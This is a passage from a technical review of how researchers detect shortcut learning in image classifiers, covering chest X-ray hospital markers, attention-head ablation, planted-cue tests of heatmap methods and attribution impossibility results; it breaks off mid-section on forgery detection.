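*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that redraws a chest X-ray as if the beam had passed through the patient in the opposite direction. This direction, called the view, can become a shortcut because patients too ill to stand are more often X-rayed from the front. The researchers trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly view and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. Reversing the view changed 11%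 of predictions when there was no correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. On real X-rays, the area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

The 11% is a necessary baseline because a generator may alter more than the view. In a separate evaluation, the output of a network trained to recognise fluid matched the original label on only 73% of the reversed pictures. Some of the mismatches may be the network's mistakes, but others may be due to changes the generator made to the lungs. Without the uncorrelated classifier for comparison, a reader could mistake the effects of such changes for reliance on the view.

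A filling test can also count against a suspected cue. *PRISM* (2025) presents a generator that can remove medical devices from X-rays. In its example, a classifier still reported a device after it had been removed. The paper attributes this to the training data, where devices often accompany fluid around the lungs, so the classifier had probably learned to infer the device from the fluid. Alternatively, the edit may have left traces of the device.

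The reverse edit is also possible. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds signs of disease to a real X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists checked the edited images, which is useful because any unintended change could affect the classifier's output.

### Moving the cue

A classifier that uses both the lungs and a hospital tag may give the same answer when the tag is removed, because the lungs are enough. Adding the tag to a picture of another class is often more revealing, since the rest of that picture is evidence for a different answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Nothing else in the picture could easily explain the change.

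But pasting can leave visible edges, and the classifier may respond to those. Pasting many other patches of the same size shows how much effect the edges have. If pasting the tag doesn't change the output, that is weaker evidence than if it does, because the tag may affect the output only in its usual position or together with other features of that hospital's pictures.

### Switching off part of the network

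Researchers can switch off one attention head at a time in a vision transformer, either by setting its output to zero or by overwriting its attention weights. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) uses the second method to find heads that harm CLIP's image representations, leaving the layer's other attention operations unchanged.

If switching off a head changes the output mainly for pictures with a hospital tag, the classifier probably uses information about the tag that the head passes on. Switching off other heads provides a baseline, since removing any head may disturb the network. If the output doesn't change, either the classifier doesn't use what the head passes on, or other heads supply the same information.

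### X-ray models that learned hospital markings

The best-known medical examples come from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

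A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from both, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The combined score was higher because recognising the hospital helps to rank patients when the two sets are mixed. A rule that ignored the X-ray and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the mixed set.

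To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied where the pneumonia cases came from while keeping the overall rate at 5%. They trained a network on each set:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
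| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the original hospitals and the worse it scored on Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise on the original hospitals is large and occurs whichever of them had the higher pneumonia rate.

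Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of pictures from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Some of its heatmaps were bright on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. These heatmaps don't show that the pneumonia network used such tokens, though the study is sometimes cited as proof that it did. When the researchers divided 100 NIH pictures into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Covering the token would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital, so a test that hid only the token could have wrongly suggested that the pneumonia network didn't rely on such clues.

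#### Swapping markers between COVID-19 X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final journal version 2021) tested more directly whether the classifier relied on markings. Following several recent COVID-19 detectors, they took positive and negative training images from different sources. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, and the positives came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources could therefore predict the diagnosis.

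Their network scored 0.992 on new X-rays from these sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Training on the Spanish X-rays gave 0.995 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.70 on the first dataset, even though the positives and negatives now came from the same region. Differences in what "positive" meant in the two datasets seemed to explain little of this drop. Some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs on their X-rays, and counting only patients with visible signs as positive raised the 0.70 to just 0.74.

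The heatmaps often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and these looked different in the two sources. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative picture. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive pictures, so in another test they moved the shoulders of a negative picture to its top corners. They reported the results in log odds, which the table also converts to probabilities:

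| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive picture with the negative picture's marker | From 10.00 to 4.37 | From 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative picture with the positive picture's marker | From −13.86 to −0.01 | From 0.0001% to 49.8% |
| Negative picture with its shoulders moved up | From −11.24 to −4.77 | From 0.001% to 0.8% |

The new marker raised the predicted probability that the negative picture was positive from about one in a million to almost 50%. The probability for the positive picture stayed above 98%, so someone who checked only whether the label changed would have missed the effect.

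To control for the effect of editing the pictures, the researchers repeated each marker swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of random patches that had a larger effect and $n$ is 1,000. The reported p-values of about 0.001 and 0.005 imply that no random patch lowered the positive picture's score as much as the marker did, and four raised the negative picture's score more. This is strong evidence that the markers affected the scores of these two pictures, but it doesn't show how often markers matter across the dataset.

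DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. On the altered X-rays, the classifiers' score fell from above 0.99 to below 0.15, which means they usually ranked the X-rays in the opposite order. But the generator changed the lungs, markers and image borders together, so this result doesn't show whether the classifiers relied on shortcuts or real signs of disease. The marker swap can show this because it leaves the lungs unchanged.

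In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still listed text annotations and patient positioning among the features that models wrongly learn from.

### An attention head that responds to the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a shortcut inside the network. They started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and measured how each of its 144 attention heads distributed the CLS token's attention over the 196 patches of a chest X-ray. On the first X-ray they examined, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch containing printed text, where uniform attention would put 0.5%. The next most concentrated head put at most 12.4% on any one patch.

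They then measured this head's attention on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. In 123 of them (62%), the nine patches in the top left corner averaged more than twice as much attention per patch as the 36 in the centre. In those 123 X-rays, the corner patches averaged 1.64% each, or about 15% for all nine, compared with 4.6% under uniform attention. The 34.6% is therefore not typical of them.

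The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 NIH X-rays. Two other transformers had heads that did so in 88% and 80% of the original 200. These replications measured where the heads attend, not whether the text affects a diagnosis.

#### Grey masking and inpainting

To find out what attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a grey square. Attention to both the lungs and the corner rose. They attribute the rise at the corner to the contrast between the grey square and its surroundings. However, the square extended half a patch beyond the nine corner patches, so those patches were plain grey with no edges inside them. Outlier tokens tend to appear in plain patches, which could also explain the rise.

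They then inpainted the corner with texture from the surrounding area. Corner attention fell in 158 of the 200 pictures (79%). Attention to the centre, which they used to represent the lungs, rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the affected pictures and stayed about the same in the others (a factor of 0.99).

This is good evidence that the head attends to something in the corner, probably the text. Part of the shift towards the lungs is automatic, because attention weights add up to one, so a fall in one place means a rise elsewhere. Inpainting a different corner would have shown how much attention moves after any edit.

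#### Switching off the head

The next test used two other transformers, already fine-tuned to classify X-rays. One chooses between five labels, including pneumonia and "no finding", and the other only detects pneumonia. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in each. In the five-label classifier, they also switched it off together with two other heads:

| Classifier | Heads switched off | Predictions changed in affected pictures | Predictions changed in other pictures | p-value for the difference |
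|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia only | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five labels | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Switching off one head changed 5% of the five-label classifier's predictions, and switching off three changed about 10%. In both cases, the p-values give no good evidence that predictions changed at different rates for affected pictures and the others, but the test could have missed a modest difference. The single-head comparison involves only ten changed predictions, six for affected pictures and four for the others.

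#### Two explanations

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the text redundantly, so other heads make up for the ones they switched off. They reject the idea that the signal is too weak to matter, because inpainting had confirmed the head's response to the text. But a head can respond strongly to text without the classifier using its output, and switching off such a head would produce the same results.

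Several details fit this second explanation at least as well. The head already favoured the corner after training on ordinary photographs, before the network could have learned any link between hospital text and disease. The text could be a shortcut only if it were correlated with disease in the training data, which the paper assumes but doesn't measure.

Switching off three heads is also a weak test of redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads because the heads' attention was concentrated on a few patches, but they don't show that those patches were in the corner. If these heads don't respond to the text, switching them off can't remove a second copy of the information about it.

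They also fine-tuned the original transformer on 200 X-rays, after which 121 of the 123 affected pictures were still affected. They argue that the head kept its focus because the text helps predict the diagnosis. But fine-tuning changes weights mainly in proportion to their effect on the error, so a head with little influence on the output would also stay much the same.

#### The missing experiment

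Running the fine-tuned classifiers on the inpainted pictures would help separate the two explanations. Inpainting removes the text before any head can process it, so other heads could not make up for the loss. Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured only the head's attention after inpainting and reported no classifier outputs for those pictures.

| Explanation | Output after switching off the head | Output after inpainting the text |
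|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the text, and several heads encode it | Little change | Changes mainly in affected pictures |
| The classifier does not use the text | Little change | Little change |

The experiment would need inpainting elsewhere in the picture as a control. It would also need a check that the head favours the corner in the fine-tuned classifiers, since the paper identified that head in the original transformer. Even if inpainting the text changed the output, this would show only that the classifier uses the text, not that it relies on this head, because other heads might carry the information.

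The paper claims that this shortcut is "completely invisible to output-level evaluation", but the only output-level test it reports is switching off heads. DeGrave and colleagues showed that their network relied on markers by editing the pictures and comparing the outputs, without knowing which part of the network was responsible.

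## How often the maps reveal a planted shortcut

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell how often its heatmaps are right. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding an artificial cue, such as a small square, to the training pictures of one class, and they confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the model's heatmaps highlight the cue, or whether people looking at the heatmaps can identify it. To measure how often the method gives false alarms, they also test it on a second model that does not rely on the cue.

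### Randomising the network

An earlier kind of test checked only whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In a 2018 paper on sanity checks, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't learn anything general from. If a heatmap looks much the same after either change, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

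Maps from plain input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, which lets only positive gradients through the backward pass, still produced similar maps when the later layers were randomized. Its maps look sharp and convincing, but much of what they show is the edges in the picture.

Passing these tests is easier than revealing a shortcut. A random network differs from a trained one in almost every way, but a network that relies on a hospital tag may otherwise closely resemble one that doesn't.

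### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They paired each cue with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

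To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" (here, "faulty") if more than 85% switched, and "normal" (here, "sound") if, for every class and cue, fewer than 10% did.

The study tested four gradient-based heatmaps: input gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. It didn't test raw attention, rollout or Grad-CAM, so the results don't directly apply to them. The networks were also convolutional, and the leakage between parts seen in vision transformers could make a planted cue harder to locate.

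The researchers compared maps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

- The known-cue measure compares a faulty model's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map, in which only the cue is bright. A high score is good.
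- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a faulty and a sound model give for a picture without the cue. A high score is bad, because someone who doesn't know about the cue would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a picture with the cue. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model looks as if it relies on the cue. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

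The results for the tag in the hand X-rays were:

| Map | Known cue | False alarm, compared with the ideal map | False alarm, compared with the faulty model | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The faulty models' maps matched the tag fairly well, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of models that ignored the tag also matched it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. It would be hard to tell from a single map which kind of model produced it. For dog breeds, the input gradients of sound models matched the tag better than those of faulty models (0.76 against 0.71).

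The results for the stripes were similar, but the maps largely did not reveal the blur. In the hand X-rays, the known-cue score for the blur was between 0.13 and 0.21, and it did not exceed 0.35 in any task. This may be because blurring removes the sharp edges that gradient maps tend to highlight, and because few viewers would think of a smooth background as a cue.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it. The maps need to be computed for pictures that contain the cue and for the class associated with it. Even then, the false-alarm scores show that a bright tag does not establish that the model relies on it.

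### What people concluded from the maps

In the same study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

One group saw only the model's predictions, and another saw SmoothGrad maps. A third saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a named concept, such as floppy ears, that the user illustrates with example pictures. The last group saw the training pictures with the most influence on each prediction. The median ratings were:

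| Participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who did not know about the shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method. Only participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave the model a median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

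The maps may still have helped a little. Among uninformed participants, the median for the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone, and the researchers mark the SmoothGrad result as statistically significant. But one-point differences call for caution, because informed participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a higher median than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

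These results look much worse than those of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose maps led 25 of 27 students to name snow as a possible cue, but the tasks were different. The students saw two mistakes that pointed to the snow and only had to name a feature the classifier might be using, while the 200 participants had to decide whether to recommend a model.

Earlier user studies also gave mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2020 study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. In a 2021 study, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

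People can also like a map that doesn't help them find a model's faults. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated 60 pairs of pictures and gradient maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can help people choose a readable map, but a high trust rating would be a bad result if the model were faulty.

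### Is a difference between two maps a warning?

The cause-for-concern scores for the hand X-rays seem to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that maps of pictures without the tag don't reveal an unknown shortcut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps from faulty and sound models was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. A user who had maps from both models might therefore have noticed that something was wrong.

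This difference is a usable warning only if the maps of two sound models differ less from each other. They may not, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can have quite different gradients. A similarity of 0.37 would be a clear warning if two sound models scored about 0.70, but it would not help detect the shortcut if they also scored about 0.37. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

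The comparison would need many pairs of sound models, because the spread matters as well as the average. If those pairs average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 0.37 is unremarkable, but if the standard deviation is 0.02, it is four standard deviations below the average. The models would also need the same design, training procedure and test pictures, since any of these could change the maps.

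#### Training a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts whether a heatmap came from a faulty model.

For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind. Its accuracy on maps from the remaining 30 of each kind is the explainer divergence score, so 50% is chance. Because the test uses new models, differences between individual sound models can't produce a high score by themselves. The results for Integrated Gradients were:

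| Cue | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, other classes without the cue | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

For 3D shapes, the second classifier was almost always right, even when the picture didn't contain the cue and belonged to a class that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps.

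They also tested the similarity scores on artificial heatmaps. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise, so it could not separate a perfect method from a useless one. The second classifier could, with an accuracy of 82% for ideal maps and 51% for noise. Noise can score close to 0 or close to 1 on structural similarity, probably depending on how the values are scaled, so a fixed scale from "weak" to "high" can be misleading.

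The reply shows that the maps contain information, but a developer could not easily use it. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 models that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such collection. The second classifier's high accuracy on unrelated pictures may also come from recognising a difference in training data, whether or not the models relied on the cue. The paper's overview describes the sound models as trained on a clean dataset, so they may never have seen the cue. A better control would be sound models trained on pictures in which the cue is equally common in every class.

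#### Comparing with a balanced model

A developer is more likely to have one or two reference models than 140. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applied the three-model comparison described above to whole datasets. Its method combines each model's heatmaps into a single ranking of regions before computing the partial correlation.

The researchers planted a correlation between hair colour and gender in celebrity faces by leaving only 50 exceptions among 10,000 training pictures. With a ResNet50 network, the partial correlation was about 0.96. It fell as they added exceptions, and eventually became negative. In chest X-rays, where they made fluid around the lungs correlate with sex, the partial correlation fell from about 0.9 towards zero. The measure followed the strength of the planted correlation, which is better evidence than a single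 high score.

Measuring how much information the network's features contain would not have been a good substitute. For faces, a simple classifier could recognise gender from the faulty model's features with an area under the curve of 0.982, and from the balanced model's features with 0.972, although the balanced model was much more accurate on the worst-affected group.

The researchers shuffled the regions 10,000 times to test whether an agreement could be due to chance. Shuffling treats every region as independent, but neighbouring regions of an enlarged Grad-CAM map are usually similar, so the test may count chance agreement as significant too often. A second balanced model, trained from different starting weights, would give a more direct baseline.

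### Bright cues attract heatmaps anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included the control in which the cue is equally common in both classes. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of convolutional networks. The watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first group's training data, on 50% of each in the second group's, and on none in the third group's.

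The first group learned the shortcut. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 92.3% on pictures with the same correlation between watermark and animal to 79.0% on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored about 89% on both sets of pictures.

The researchers then compared the brightness of the watermark area with the average for the whole map, using Deconvolution (an early relative of Guided Backprop), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. On pictures with the watermark, this area was about twice as bright as average for all three groups. On the same pictures without the watermark, its brightness was about average, even for networks that had learned the shortcut.

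The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% or 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most weight. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use a network, also highlighted the watermark.

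Part of the reason is how the maps are computed. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by its distance from a baseline, which is often black, so bright pixels tend to get higher values. To test this, the researchers reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The networks classified the pictures about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark area less weight than the same area in pictures without a watermark.

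A second experiment used overall brightness as the cue, which has no specific location in a picture. In the training data, many pictures of animals were darker than usual and many pictures of vehicles were lighter. For most methods, the share of the map assigned to brightness depended on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether brightness had predicted the label in training.

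Some of the bright watermarks in these results may not be false alarms. A network trained on the balanced pictures may still need to process the watermark, for example to work out the colour of the fur underneath. Its output would then depend on those pixels even though the watermark is not a shortcut. The researchers also used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". They did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or attention maps.

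Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the source tag on horse pictures. The results from Clark and colleagues suggest that the bright tag in those heatmaps was weak evidence by itself. The conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed it by editing the pictures.

#### Increasing the reliance step by step

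An explanation that reflects what a model uses should change as the model relies more on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) applies this test to methods that score named concepts instead of pixels. As more training pictures contain the planted shortcut, the classifier becomes less accurate on clean pictures, so the scores for real concepts should fall too.

One method explains a network through a simpler substitute model, and its scores moved in the wrong direction. On celebrity faces, their correlation with clean accuracy was −0.84, because the scores jumped when every relevant training picture had the shortcut. On a second dataset, it was −0.28, which could easily be due to chance. Naming the parts of a picture can still help. It helped Hinns and Martens detect a watermark that was on only about 15% of the training pictures of zebras.

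### When the cue is missing from the test picture

A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut may well look at pictures that don't contain it. Two small experiments with Grad-CAM gave opposite results in this situation.

#### A marker in the corner

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles. He put a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile in the training data. The network was 98.0% accurate on marked test pictures and 63.0% accurate on clean ones, so it clearly relied on the marker. A network trained without the marker scored 83.5% and 86.5%. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the marker's position:

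| Network | Test pictures | Input gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The marker covers about 2.4% of the picture, so randomly placed peaks would land on it far less often than 92% of the time. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more reliable detector when the cue isn't visible.

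This could be genuine detection. Every automobile in training had the marker, so an empty corner is evidence for "cat", and a faithful map might highlight it. The network might also have become generally sensitive to that corner, and the map would then be correct to highlight it, because adding a marker there would change the classification.

But the peak could also be a positional artifact. The network applies the same filters everywhere and pools the results over the whole picture, so it can't directly treat the top left corner differently. If its layers pad the borders with zeros, as is common, the corner has a distinctive pattern even without a white square. A feature that learned to respond to a white square next to the border might respond weakly to that pattern in every picture. Grad-CAM would then peak in the corner even if the response there had almost no effect on the output. The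 peak test can't rule this out, because it ignores how large the peak is.

The network trained without the marker never had a peak in the corner on marked pictures, which makes an artifact common to all networks less likely. But Birchfield doesn't report that network's peaks on clean pictures, and he trained only one network of each kind. A stronger test would train several networks with the marker in different places. If the peak moved with the marker, even to the middle of the picture, border effects could not explain it. Changing the contents of the empty corner would show whether the output depends on that corner.

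If a corner were bright on the map but empty in the picture 92% of the time, a developer would have good reason to investigate. But the result may not generalise. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, the watermark's position was no brighter than average on pictures without it. They used different mapping methods and a weaker correlation, and they measured average brightness instead of the peak.

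#### A patch that appears only in training

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), the shortcut was a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that the network had used the right part of the picture but misclassified the animal.

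Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training data instead. For each training picture, their method computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that picture. It then compares the direction of this change with the direction that would reduce the error on the test picture:

$$S = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

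Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a picture and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A score near 1 means that training on one picture would also improve the network's performance on the other, while a negative score means it would worsen it. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training picture's pixels, which gives a heatmap of that picture.

The most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps were bright on the square. The presence of the square in these pictures is weak evidence, because every training sheep apparently had one. The heatmaps are more informative, since they could have highlighted the animal instead.

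Beyond this single example, the researchers ran a larger test with small pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles. They varied the share of training dogs that carried a patch from 0% to 100%, then added the same patch to ships in the test set. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network mistook patched ships for dogs more often, and more of the brightest pixels in the training heatmaps fell on the patch. Because the test pictures contained the patch, this test does not measure how often the method can explain mistakes on pictures without one.

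When a shortcut is absent from the test picture, it makes sense to look at the training data, but the viewer still has to recognise the shortcut there. Even with a heatmap, a slight difference in blur or compression would be much harder to spot in a training picture than an obvious red square.

### What mathematics rules out

The experiments above test particular methods on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties.

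The first property, completeness, means that the values for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output $f$ for the picture $x$ and its average output for a baseline $b$, such as a black picture:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(b)]$$

The second property, linearity, applies to models that add up a separate effect for each feature. It requires each feature to get the value it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which assigns credit by averaging over many combinations of features.

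Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. By completeness, the feature's attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The user wants to know whether a small change to the feature would change the output. Each model's output follows a straight line between the points in the table and continues along the same line beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Do small changes near 1 matter? |
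|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Models A and B have the same attribution value, as do C and D, so the attribution can't be used to answer the user's question. The user is asking about changes close to the picture, but the attribution depends on what the model does at the baseline, which is far from the picture.

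Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any complete and linear method under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. For any rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether a feature matters:

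$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of identifying a feature that matters, and specificity is the chance of ruling out one that doesn't. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it already reaches the limit.

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models the user can't rule out. The theorem therefore shows that these methods offer no guarantee without further assumptions, not that they are wrong half the time on ordinary trained networks. Plain gradients can still answer the question perfectly if the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't cover raw attention, rollout or Grad-CAM because they are not complete, but they may still be unreliable.

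The researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of small pictures and tried to identify pixels that strongly affected the output. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than chance. But each feature in this test was a single pixel, which rarely has much effect by itself, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a map can pick out a hospital tag made up of hundreds of pixels.

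*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising if simple scores can't describe a very complex model. It offers a different impossibility result, in which attribution to individual features fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. This suits images, where the individual pixels of a tag mean little on their own.

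Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. By their formula, a single feature would need only five runs. A developer who already suspects a tag can fade the whole tag in and out as one feature, which takes far fewer runs than searching every combination of its pixels.

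## Changing the training after a diagnosis

If an intervention confirms that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag, its developers can change the training data so that the tag no longer predicts the label, disrupt the tag during training, or penalise the network for attending to it. They can also leave the network as it is and suppress the tag's region in each image at classification time. Any of these can make the heatmap look better without stopping the network from using the tag.

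### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to train on pictures in which the cue is equally common in every class, so that the cue alone no longer helps predict the label. Achara and colleagues trained networks this way as references for their audits, using about as many pictures as for the biased networks. They measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute, such as blond women and blond men. For vision transformers, balancing the data reduced this gap from 24–42 percentage points to 6–14 across the five datasets. Convolutional networks improved about as much on four datasets, but on tissue samples the gap fell only from 40 points to 28.

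Balancing requires enough exceptions, such as pneumonia patients without the tag, and these may be rare or expensive to collect. Balancing also removes only the correlation that someone has identified, so X-rays balanced by sex may still contain a tag that predicts the diagnosis. Even without the shortcut, the remaining evidence can be hard to learn, as it was for the forgery detectors trained on inpainted photographs with their original backgrounds restored.

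### Erasing the regions a detector relies on

Developers who can't collect balanced data can disrupt the pictures they have. Wang and Deng (2021), in *Representative Forgery Mining for Fake Face Detection*, proposed an early method that uses a heatmap to decide what to erase. For each training picture $x$, it computes how strongly each pixel affects the difference between the "fake" and "real" scores:

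$$M(x) = \max_{\text{colour}} \left|\frac{\partial y^{\text{fake}}}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial y^{\text{real}}}{\partial x}\right|$$

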